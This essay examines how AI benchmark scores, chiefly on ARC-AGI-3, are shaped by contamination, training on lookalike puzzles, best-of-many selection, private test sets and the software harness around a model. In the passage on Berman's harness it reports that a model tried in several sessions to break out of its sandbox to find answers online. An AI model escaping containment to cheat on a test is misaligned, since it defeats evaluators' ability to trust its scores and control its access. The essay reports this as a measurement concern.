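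Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, write that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems' scores become too similar to distinguish them. They list contamination and the pressure on developers to optimise for the test among the reasons benchmarks lose their usefulness.

Outsiders rarely see training data, so they have to infer contamination from its effects. If a model does worse on new questions than on old ones, it may have memorised the old ones, or the new ones may be harder. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a review of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn against diagnosing the cause of a misleading score from symptoms like this without separate evidence of the mechanism.

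*Task-specific overfitting* means gains on known test items that don't carry over to new ones. Contamination is a common cause, but a system can overfit without any training. Someone who has played the public ARC-AGI-3 games can write the solutions into the software around a model. To demonstrate this, the ARC Prize Foundation released a program that replays human players' moves. It scores 100% on every public game but can't play new ones.

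Most cases are less blatant. A developer changes something, checks the score on the 25 public games, keeps the change if the score went up, and repeats this a few hundred times. The system ends up suited to the quirks of those games, even though nobody wrote a solution into it. The foundation can't stop developers from working this way, so its official leaderboard never shows scores on the public games.

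### Training on lookalike tasks

Hiding the test tasks prevents developers from memorising them, but a developer can still prepare a system for that kind of task. If the resulting gains on one benchmark's style of task don't carry over to other kinds, the result is *domain-specific overfitting*. The foundation describes a cheap way to produce it:

1. A model writes new puzzles in the style of the public ones.
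2. The model tries to solve them and writes out its reasoning.
3. A program checks the answers. This is easy for grid puzzles, because a generator can write each puzzle's rule as a short program that also produces the correct output.
4. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers.
5. The improved model writes and solves more puzzles, and the cycle repeats.

Nobody has to write or mark the puzzles by hand, so the loop can run through millions of them. Suppose that ARC-style puzzles draw on 200 basic ideas, such as "cells fall" or "the largest object changes colour". There are 19,900 ways to combine two of these ideas, about 1.3 million ways to combine three, and about 65 million to combine four. Two million generated puzzles could cover every pair many times over and most of the triples, but only about 3% of the combinations of four. The model would then probably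 have practised the combination in a hidden three-idea puzzle, even if the puzzle had never been made public. The foundation worries that a model with this much practice has little or no need to adapt during the test.

The foundation cites a line from its test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think as evidence that this has already happened to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. The model received each grid as an array of digits, and the prompt didn't mention ARC-AGI or explain which digit stood for which colour. Yet in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, which are the colours ARC uses for those digits.

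The match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Someone picking two different colours at random from a palette of ten would get both right one time in 90. The numbering that programmers know from text terminals doesn't explain the match either, because it makes 3 yellow and 6 cyan. Gemini 3 had almost certainly learned from ARC material, and it recognised the format from the grids alone.

But ARC's public tasks have been online since 2019, and so have papers and solver programs that use the same colours. The model could have learned the colour code from ordinary web text. The line doesn't show that Google generated lookalike puzzles, or that any hidden task leaked. It also doesn't show how many points the familiarity added, since knowing that 3 means green doesn't help anyone work out that cells fall. The foundation's broader claim is plausible because the loop is easy to run and companies want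 high scores, but this is weak evidence for it.

Open competitors do disclose this kind of training. According to the foundation, NVIDIA's NVARC team generated synthetic puzzles for its winning entry in 2025, which used a model with 4 billion parameters and scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. So training on lookalike puzzles didn't guarantee a high score, at least with a small model. In 2026 Frieder recorded coding agents at work and built the system so that the model could learn from the recordings by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. One selected entry in each track used weights trained this way. Frieder credits the results to many choices working together rather than to any single component.

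### When practice produces real skill

People also get good at things by practising. A student who works through a thousand algebra problems isn't cheating, and programmers don't mind that coding models have practised on coding problems.

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, shows how hard it is to tell practice from cheating. It scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, up from the previous record of 7.8%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that it also completed five public games that no model had beaten before, and credits strong logical reasoning. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the test's format became public, and so could have trained it on similar games. Anthropic hasn't explained the gain.

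Guanghan Ning ran Opus 5 on Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games. It scored 43.4, a statistical tie with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. Its gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game built from common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on data from the genre.

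Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, replied that one weak game could be an isolated setback. Opus 4.8 also beats Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, though it scores far lower overall. Kamradt added that a puzzle with familiar mechanics may not test novelty. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall, but much less than on ARC-AGI-3. He compared this to coding, where models first saturated small tests such as HumanEval, then faced competitions with frequently updated problems, and eventually became useful coding agents. On this view, developers put the most effort into the best-known test first, and broader skill comes later.

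I think the two accounts are compatible: Opus 5 probably became better at interactive puzzles in general and better still at ARC's kind.

It is still unclear how well the score measures general intelligence. Chollet's formula divides by the relevant knowledge a system starts with, so practice on similar games can raise a system's skill while making that skill weaker evidence of an ability to learn. This needn't matter to a company that wants a good puzzle-solver, but it matters a great deal to someone who expects a high ARC score to predict how quickly a system will learn an unfamiliar job. For that reason, the foundation tries to discount gains from direct targeting when it reports scores on its official leaderboard.

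### Choosing the best of many variants

A developer can also inflate a score without training on anything like the test, by trying many versions of a system and reporting the best result. For example, a system that scores either 48 or 52 with equal chance on each run averages 50 points. The best of two runs is 48 only if both score 48, which happens a quarter of the time, so the best of two averages (¼ × 48) + (¾ × 52) = 51. The best of five averages about 51.9, even though the system hasn't improved.

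In practice, chance can produce more than two different scores, so the best score keeps rising slowly with more runs. The table uses an assumed bell curve of scores centered on 50, with a standard deviation of 2 points, close to the 1.94 that Nguyen and Trinh measured for identical runs of NVARC.

| Runs tried | Average of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 51.1 |
| 5 | 52.3 |
| 10 | 53.1 |
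| 20 | 53.7 |

A better system that averages 52 but gets only one run would lose to the best of ten about two times in three.

When the versions differ in true ability, part of the gain is real. Suppose ability and luck each vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest-scoring of ten versions would then be about 4.4 points above the average version, and it would keep about half of that lead on a fresh test.

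*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this practice on Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena. Visitors type a prompt, read two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into ratings. Arena allowed some companies to test several versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. Singh and colleagues found none from academic labs.

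To test how much chance affects a rating, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. A company that published only the higher rating would still have gained four places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

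The size of the effect with many versions is less clear. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in their summary of the simulation, but about 50 points from 20 versions in their main text. More versions should add more points, so the two figures can't describe the same simulation. Several of the researchers also disclose that they worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. Neither problem affects the basic argument, which follows from the arithmetic of picking the highest score.

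Private testing also gave companies more of Arena's prompts to learn from. Singh and colleagues trained models with a fixed budget and varied the share of training data that came from Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, but brought limited benefits on other tasks. This experiment shows domain-specific overfitting more clearly than the Gemini 3 evidence does, because the researchers controlled the training data and also tested the models on other tasks.

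They recommend that Arena publish every score permanently and limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three. Much of the protection comes from disclosure. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a headline score of 99.9%, which is the best of six reasoning settings with OpenAI's own context-management software. ARC Prize published all six results, and the lowest was 96.7%, so readers can see that the choice of setting made little difference.

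Selection can also happen within a single score. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 first, used Claude Fable 5 to rerun any game that scored below 80, and kept the higher result for each game. They disclose this rule, but the resulting score can't be compared fairly with that of a model that gets one attempt per game.

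### What happened when researchers rebuilt ImageNet

Years of tuning against the same test don't always ruin it. After researchers had competed for almost a decade on the test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new one (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, gave paid workers the original labelling instructions, and selected 10,000 images.

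Every model did worse on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The drop has three possible sources:

*A*(old test) − *A*(new test) = [*A*(old test) − *A*(old source)] + [*A*(old source) − *A*(new source)] + [*A*(new source) − *A*(new test)]

Here *A* is a model's accuracy, and a "source" is the whole supply of images from which a test set is drawn. The first bracket is the benefit of tuning to the images in the old test. The second is any difference in difficulty between the two sources, and the third is luck in drawing the new sample. With 10,000 images, luck accounts for only about one percentage point either way.

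To test whether tuning or harder images caused the drop in accuracy, Recht and colleagues compared models from different years. Later models had been through more rounds of tuning on the old test, so tuning would have made them lose the most accuracy on the new one. Instead, they lost slightly less than earlier models. AlexNet, an early neural network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, while the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Across all models, each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. The ranking barely changed, with the top model slipping to third and AlexNet staying in 64th place. When the researchers kept only the easiest new images, accuracies almost exactly matched the original ones, so they concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

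This is good evidence that repeated tuning can leave a ranking intact even when the absolute scores are fragile. It is less reassuring about language models, because the image models were trained on data separate from the test, whereas a language model may have been trained on the test itself. Both ImageNet tests also contained the same kind of photograph, so a model that was good only at that kind would have done well on both.

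The Witness results come closer to testing for that problem in a current language model, and the ranking did change. ARC Prize put Anthropic's Fable-class models at around 20% on ARC-AGI-3, well behind Opus 5, but Fable 5 and Opus 5 tied on Witness. But Witness is a different benchmark, not a rebuilt ARC-AGI-3, so it may also reward somewhat different skills.

### Keeping test tasks out of reach

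ARC Prize's main defence is to report top scores only on tasks that developers haven't seen. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the fully private set as "theoretically free from leakage". But a private set becomes less reliable with repeated use, because each score reveals something about the hidden tasks. If a team adds one operation to its program and solves one more task, it learns that the operation is probably useful for a hidden puzzle. ARC Prize acknowledged in 2024 that contestants had made about 10,000 submissions against the same 100 private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, which had not changed since 2019.

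ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public tasks for every private one, which gave developers plenty to train on. ARC-AGI-3 has only 25 public games, along with 55 semi-private and 55 fully private ones. The ARC Prize Foundation also drew the hidden games from a different distribution, with a wider range of mechanics and little overlap with the public games. Training on generated variations of the public games should therefore help developers less.

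The designers also had a test for whether two games were too alike. They compared the length of a single program that solves both games with the combined length of two programs that each solve one. If the single program was at least 50% shorter, the games probably weren't distinct enough. For example, if the separate programs took 300 and 500 lines, a single program of 400 lines or fewer would suggest the games were too alike.

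To limit leaks from the semi-private set, ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* requires every provider to sign a zero-data-retention agreement, a promise not to keep what the testers send. This promise matters more the more a model is tested. For example, ARC Prize's published results for GPT-6 Astra cover six reasoning settings in two software set-ups, for a total of twelve passes through the semi-private games. ARC Prize can't inspect a company's servers, which is partly why it plans to release a new version of the benchmark roughly every year.

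The policy also requires web search to be turned off during tests and bars companies from using the evaluations as a development tool, which limits their ability to choose between models by their hidden scores. A company that targets the evaluation sets risks losing its results and being permanently banned. Commercial providers must also earn more than $10 million a month, on the theory that customers won't keep paying for a model that is good only at benchmarks. That should discourage a company from building a model that only solves puzzles, but it doesn't prevent one from adding a few million puzzles to the training data of a model that is useful for other things.

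### Comparing public and hidden scores

ARC Prize also compares a system's scores on public and semi-private tasks. It verifies an outside team's open-source system only if the two scores differ by no more than 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. A much higher public score would suggest that the team had tuned its system to the public tasks.

Over time, though, ARC Prize treats a *narrowing* gap as a possible warning. The earlier formula for a system that remembers some of the rules shows why. If the system has ability *a* and recalls a share *f* of the rules in each set, the gap between its public and hidden scores is

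100 × (*f* for public tasks − *f* for hidden tasks) × (1 − *a*)

A system with an ability of 0.6 that recalls half the public rules and none of the hidden ones would score 80 on the public tasks and 60 on the hidden ones. If the hidden tasks leaked and the system then recalled 40% of their rules, its hidden score would rise to 76 and the gap would shrink from 20 points to 4.

The gap would also shrink to 4 points if nothing leaked and the system's ability rose to 0.92, giving scores of 96 and 92. In this simple case, an evaluator could tell this apart from a leak by checking whether the public score had also risen. Training on lookalike puzzles is harder to detect, because it can make the rules in both sets familiar without leaking any tasks. The comparison therefore helps detect leaks and tuning to public tasks, but it is poor at detecting domain-specific overfitting.

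The three-point tolerance between scores on ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation and semi-private sets looks too strict to separate tuning from luck. Each set has 120 tasks. If both were drawn at random from the same pool of tasks, a system able to solve half the pool would get scores within three points of each other only about one time in three. ARC Prize matched the sets for difficulty, which should help, but a system that wasn't tuned to the public set could still fail.

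For the best models on ARC-AGI-1, comparing scores on public and hidden tasks has almost stopped working as a check for leaks. ARC Prize's *Results* lists ten entries, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with exactly 98.5%. A model with that score on the hidden tasks can score at most 1.5 points higher on the public ones, whether or not anything has leaked.

ARC-AGI-3 has a different problem, because ARC Prize has contradicted itself about which set of games is easier. In its April 2026 paper, the foundation called the public games "materially easier" than the private ones for both people and AI. In the November 2026 version of its testing policy, it describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones and expects semi-private scores to be higher, without explaining the reversal.

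Zeng and colleagues report a result that favours the earlier account. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones. But each public game is worth four percentage points, so the difference is less than one and a half games. Which set is harder may also depend on the system, and the public games may be harder for newer models than they were for older ones.

If the public games are easier, a higher semi-private score is suspicious, but if they are harder, it is what a system that was not tuned to the public games should get. The 15-point tolerance applies in either direction, and Sol would pass under both accounts. The two defences are also in tension, because the more the hidden games differ from the public ones by design, the less can be inferred about tuning from a gap between the scores.

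### Claude Fable 5 and the cost of secrecy

In June 2026 the rule on data retention kept Claude Fable 5, a leading model, off the leaderboard. Anthropic required that it retain data sent to the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on those terms, but said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. Refusing made sense because ARC Prize has so few hidden tasks, and a single run exposes a whole semi-private set.

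ARC Prize's results list now shows Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, under the date 9 June 2026, with no score for ARC-AGI-3. The list doesn't show when the test took place or what Anthropic agreed to. Given the testing policy, the most likely explanation is that Anthropic waived the retention requirement for ARC Prize. The later Fable 5.2 has scores on all three versions, including 97.72% on ARC-AGI-3.

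Secrecy also limits what other researchers can check. ARC Prize publishes models' answers and costs on the public tasks, along with replays of ARC-AGI-3 games, but only a few people can check the hidden tasks for mistakes. The ten identical scores of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 suggest that the best models may all be failing the same few puzzles. Those puzzles could be unusually hard, or they could be ambiguous or have a wrong answer key, and outsiders can't tell which.

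Three outside academics review ARC Prize's methods and policy, but they don't review every result. Outsiders also have to trust ARC Prize to follow its own rules. The policy caps the cost of each semi-private run at $10,000, yet ARC Prize reported costs of $17,332 to $49,791 for its GPT-6 Astra runs on ARC-AGI-3. There may be a harmless reason, such as donated computing credits, which the policy allows, but the policy includes no exception to the cap.

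Sarma and colleagues still recommend hidden test sets under strict access controls, run by organisations outside the leading AI companies, because anyone can train on a task once it is public. Critics of ARC scores face the same trade-off between preventing training and allowing inspection. Ning kept Witness private so that systems couldn't be trained on it, but this means other researchers can't inspect the unfamiliar game on which Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor.

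## How the software around a model changes its score

A language model turns text into text, so it can't press a key in a game by itself. Testers connect the model to the game with a harness, software that passes the model its observations, manages its memory and carries out its actions. Changing the harness can affect a score as much as changing the model. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games with one harness and 99.9% with another.

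Harnesses can also help with grid puzzles, as Berman's evolutionary search did on ARC-AGI-1. But ARC Prize uses no agent harness in its official tests of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. In those tests, a model receives a task and returns a grid, and it doesn't need to remember anything between requests. An ARC-AGI-3 game can last for hundreds of moves, so a model that can't remember what it has learned will struggle.

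### What a harness does on each turn

On each turn of an interactive test, a simple harness does the following:

1. It writes out the current state of the game as text. For ARC-AGI-3, that means a grid of 64 by 64 colour numbers.
2. It adds the instructions and a record of earlier turns.
3. If the result is too long for the model, it shortens the record.
4. It sends everything to the model, which reasons and then names an action.
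5. It carries out the action and stores some or all of the model's reply for the next turn.

A model can lose information when the harness shortens the record or stores the reply. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes both losses in the harness ARC Prize used that summer. OpenAI's models do most of their thinking in private messages before they answer, and the harness discarded those messages after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had written beside them.

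Suppose a model presses "up" and a red block moves left. The model works out that the controls are rotated 90 degrees and that it has to get the block to a door in the top right corner. If it writes only "moving red block" in its note, it has to work all this out again on the next turn, but it can carry on if it writes "controls rotated, up = left; goal: door, top right". With a harness like this, a score depends partly on how well the model writes notes to itself.

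The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each grid has 4,096 cells and takes up at least one character per cell, so the conversation could hold at most 42 grids. Anything the model saw only on move 10 was gone by about move 52. ARC Prize quotes a note that Astra wrote at frame 708 of one game. By then, a model with this harness would have lost most of the game's record, including the early moves, when a player finds out what the keys do.

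Other harnesses lose less information. Some use compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary. The summary also leaves out detail, but it can keep an important discovery however old it is. Frieder's agents keep their notes in files, which remain when the software clears the model's context. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and colleagues won first place in ARC Prize's 2026 paper track with an approach that keeps a complete history and lets the model search it with code.

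### Why ARC Prize first ruled out special harnesses

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, it barred special harnesses from its official leaderboard. The launch paper cited the Duke harness, which raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize later compared the Duke harness to a contest entry by Tufa Labs, in which a small model plays by writing and running Python. The entry turns the board into Python variables, so each game becomes a coding problem.

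ARC Prize worried, as Chollet had about chess programs, that engineers would deserve part of the credit for a score. The Duke result supports this, because a general improvement should have helped with both games. But two games chosen to make a point aren't enough to show how often the harness helped. Opus 4.6 got both the 97.1% and the official score of zero, so it evidently had most of the ability it needed for that game, and the official set-up didn't bring it out.

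The official test still needed a harness, and ARC Prize had to make choices about it. ARC Prize's thread *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, which announced a score of 1.5%, included a link to a change in the organisation's default instructions. The instructions now explicitly invited the model to carry context forward along with its action. Models tested before this change had received less encouragement to take notes, and notes mattered a great deal in this test.

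According to the same thread, Opus 4.8 cost more than $10,000 to test on 55 games, or over $180 a game, and ARC Prize would set a hard spending limit per game from then on. That limit is also part of the test conditions, because it can end a slow model's game before the model has worked out the rules.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the two settings

OpenAI was puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, got a verified score of only 7.8% on the semi-private games in July. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5, had scored 0.4%.

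ARC Prize staff had already studied GPT-5.5's failures for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, reviewing the logs of every public game that the two models had played. They listed carrying lessons from one level to the next among the abilities that the games require. OpenAI researchers saw similar failures when they examined some of Sol's attempts, in which the model thought for a long time about each action but made no progress. But they attributed much of this to the harness. If a model loses its reasoning after every key press, it will seem bad at carrying lessons forward even if it has that ability, so the logs alone can't show whether it does.

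OpenAI reran the 25 public games, but let Sol keep its private reasoning between turns and compacted old messages instead of dropping them. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. It finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the same action-based scale.

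OpenAI had an interest in the result because it ran this experiment on its own model and ended the post by recommending its newer programming interface. It also published no score for either setting alone, so we can't tell how much each contributed. But the fall in tokens fits OpenAI's explanation, because a model that remembers its plan doesn't have to interpret the game from scratch on every move. ARC Prize's own tests of a later model are also consistent with it.

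The 38.3% comes from the public games, so the right comparison is with 13.3%, not the verified 7.8%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares it with the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 scored that month, but Opus 5 was playing the semi-private games with the official harness. Because both the games and the harness were different, these figures don't show which model was better.

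Chollet replied that ARC Prize would still exclude harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or containing knowledge of its format. It would accept general settings that every customer can use and that the company did not develop for ARC-AGI-3. He conceded that using different settings for different companies created "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

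The Decoder read the reply as an admission that the official test had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. It also raised the unsettled question of whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of interface without features that Anthropic's interface already offered. If it had, the two companies' models were tested under different conditions even though the official rules were the same.

Chollet's distinction is sensible but hard to enforce. A company can improve compaction for all its customers and still test each change on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, which would partly tune a general setting to the benchmark.

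### One model with four harnesses

Other developers changed much more than two settings. They have access only to the public games, and ARC Prize does not verify the scores they report. Sol's results show how much software alone can change a score on the same 25 games.

| Harness | What the model gets | Sol's score on the public games |
|---|---|---|
| Official | Past moves and its own notes; oldest messages dropped | 13.3% |
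| OpenAI's settings | Private reasoning kept; long conversations summarised | 38.3% (self-reported) |
| Berman's | A coding environment and a full log of the game | 73.7% (self-reported) |
| Schema | A procedure for turning the game into a program; second attempts at low-scoring games | 95.35% (self-reported) |

The set-ups differ in other ways too. For example, Berman ran Sol one step below its highest reasoning setting. But each game is worth four percentage points, so the gap between 13.3% and 73.7% amounts to 15 whole games, far more than luck would explain.

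A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), describes Jeremy Berman's harness, which consists of only a standard coding tool, one command for taking an action and a file that logs what has happened so far. Berman wrote no code specific to ARC and never told the model to build anything. With this set-up, Claude Opus 5 finished 24 of the 25 games in one pass and scored 96.2%, at a total cost of $540. It wrote 269 programs totalling almost 12,700 lines, including a parser for every game, search functions for 23 and working simulators of nine.

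凤凰网 presents this as a jump from 30.2% to 96.2%, which again mixes scores from semi-private and public games. The comparison between models is cleaner, because Berman gave Sol and Opus 5 the same games and nearly the same software. Sol scored lower and used about three times as many actions. In seven of its 25 sessions, it also tried to break out of its sandbox, the sealed-off computer it was working on, to look for answers online. Opus 5 never did. The attempts failed because the sandbox had no internet connection, but they show a drawback of richer harnesses. A model that can run code has many more ways to cheat than one that can only name a key to press, so how far its score can be trusted depends on how secure the sandbox is.

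Schema, by Zeng and colleagues, prescribes more of the method. The model first decides which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties matter. Then it writes the rules of the game as a program that predicts the effect of each action. It checks the predictions against the moves so far, revises the program when they are wrong, and plans by trying out moves inside the program. Zeng and colleagues had Sol, like the Claude models, replay its low-scoring games and kept the better results, so its 95.35% is somewhat inflated. Sol's replays used its highest reasoning setting. With Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the harness reached 98.98%.

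Several teams have since reported scores near the maximum. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, has a reported score of 99.95% with Opus 5. Its harness keeps the current board in one file and the history in another, and the model searches them with ordinary command-line tools. The Strands Agents post also lists a score of 100% for NVIDIA's AVO harness with the same model. At this level, the public games can no longer show which harness is better.

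It is unclear how much credit for these scores belongs to the model and how much to the people who built the software around it. In the 2020 contest on ARC-AGI-1, people wrote the library of operations and the computer only searched it. In Berman's runs, the model wrote its own tools after seeing each game, which looks much more like the learning Chollet wanted to measure. Schema falls in between, because the model supplied the content for a method that researchers had designed. Chollet's rule would probably exclude Schema because the researchers introduced it as a way to play these games. It is less clear whether the rule would exclude Berman's setup, since a coding tool and a log file are useful for almost any task.

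ARC Prize objects to coding tools because the people who took its tests had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad. It ran GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness built by one of its early testing partners that lets a model run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program for finding its way, then added one for combat and another for guards on patrol. It also wrote a script that compared its predictions with what happened in the game. ARC Prize therefore treats PRO-LONG's results as the combined performance of a model and its tools.

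### GPT-6 Astra's two official scores

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize published results for the model with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features built by the model's developer. For Astra, these are compaction and retained reasoning, which testers can't read. ARC Prize leaves code execution off by default.

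This is how Astra did on the semi-private games, with the cost of each run to the nearest $100:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
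| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The reasoning setting changes the score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness, but by only three with the Provider Adapter. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scores 34 points higher with reasoning off and the adapter on than it does at maximum reasoning with the Standard harness. This is probably because the model spent much of its extra reasoning in the Standard runs reconstructing what it had already worked out.

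Runs at higher reasoning effort also tended to cost less. Every move sends the record of the game to the model again, so a model that thinks longer but needs fewer moves can be cheaper to run. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens. That figure covers only 167 of the 480 combinations of game and reasoning setting, presumably the easier ones.

Oddly, the table shows that Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning when it used the Standard harness. ARC Prize doesn't explain this, and it runs each test only once, so the difference may be partly luck. A model with reasoning switched off may also work through the problem in its visible reply, where it can keep the useful parts as notes. On the low setting, it may do the same work in private messages that it then loses.

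OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Many people then compared that with Sol's 7.8%, as did Constantin's own outlet, The Next Web, in its launch coverage. As Constantin explains, Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's from the Provider Adapter. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still a large improvement over Sol in two months.

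The 92 points between 7.8% and 99.9% can't be divided into one correct share for the model and one for the harness, because the benefit of the harness depends on which model is using it. If we change the model first, Astra adds 55 points on the Standard harness and the adapter then adds 37. If we change the harness first, we need Sol's semi-private score with an adapter, but ARC Prize's results list has only its 7.78% on the Standard harness. If the missing score were 38%, close to what OpenAI measured on the public games, the harness would account for 30 points and the new model for 62.

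Constantin reports that OpenAI revised five published metrics after Astra's launch. ARC Prize's figures appear unchanged, since the scores and costs Constantin quoted four days after the launch match ARC Prize's table. The current results list shows the same top score to one more decimal place, 99.95%.

### Different harnesses, different rankings

By December, three companies had a model with results for both conditions.

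| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% or 81.2% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The sources disagree about Fable 5.2's Standard score. Faisal, writing about ARC Prize's results of 4 December, gives 81.2%, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, gives 79%. These scores could come from different reasoning settings. ARC Prize's results list doesn't show which is correct, because its only ARC-AGI-3 score for the model is 97.72%, which must come from the Provider Adapter if either lower score is right. The two lower scores differ by little more than one game out of 55, so the disagreement doesn't matter much.

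The order of the top two models depends on the harness. Fable 5.2 leads by nine to eleven points (five or six games) with the Standard harness, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads by about two points (little more than one game) with the Provider Adapter. Fable's larger lead is better evidence of a real difference, but both leads come from single runs.

The adapter adds about 48 points for Gemini 4 Argon, 30 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 17 to 19 for Fable 5.2, so testers can't convert one kind of score into the other by adding a constant. Part of the variation comes from the ceiling at 100%, which leaves a model with a high Standard score less room to improve. But the ceiling doesn't explain why Argon trails Fable 5.2 by about 30 points without the adapter and matches it with the adapter. Argon seems to depend much more on Google's memory features, or to be worse at taking notes without them.

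ARC Prize's presentation makes these differences easy to miss. In its testing policy, ARC Prize promises to label every result with the harness, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that a score may come from either harness. But the results list shows a single ARC-AGI-3 score for each model and doesn't name the harness. It lists Opus 5 at 30.16% in July and Fable 5.2 at 97.72% in November. A reader comparing them would credit Anthropic's newer model with a 68-point gain, when the gain on the Standard harness was about 50 points.

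### Which score to use

The main argument for a common interface is that it holds the software constant. If two models receive the same messages and one does better, the difference must come from the models or from how well the interface suits them. The Standard harness is also open source, and anyone can read the notes a model carries forward. Astra's notes include lines such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which show what information the model had at that point. Nobody outside OpenAI can read the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves.

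An interface can be identical for every model and still suit some better than others. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, which ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex preserve but the Standard harness removes. This is a failure of measurement invariance like those in the earlier sections, except that here the systems at a disadvantage are those designed for a different interface.

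ARC Prize answers that a future AGI should be able to solve the games even under these conditions. That is a fair demand, since a capable person who lost their train of thought after every move would soon start writing things down. But these conditions make a low Standard score ambiguous, because the model may have failed to learn the game, or may have learned it and failed to write down what it learned.

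The comparison with people also gives the Standard harness only partial support. ARC Prize's policy is to test humans and AI systems by the same procedure as far as possible. Its human testers had no code interpreter, which counts against harnesses like Berman's, but they could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. In that respect, the Provider Adapter matches the human testers' conditions more closely than the Standard harness does.

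Testing through a provider's own interface shows a system as customers use it. But comparing Astra with Argon this way means comparing two packages of model and software, and a small laboratory with a good model may not have built comparable memory features. Companies can also improve those features between tests, so a higher score from the same provider may come entirely from the software rather than from a new model.

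The Standard score is the one to use for comparing how well two models work with a bare interface, and it still separates the leading models. A business choosing a system for long tasks will learn more from the Provider Adapter score, because the business will probably use the provider's memory features too. Results like Berman's help predict what current models could do in the hands of skilled engineers, but they deserve less weight because they are self-reported and come from public games.

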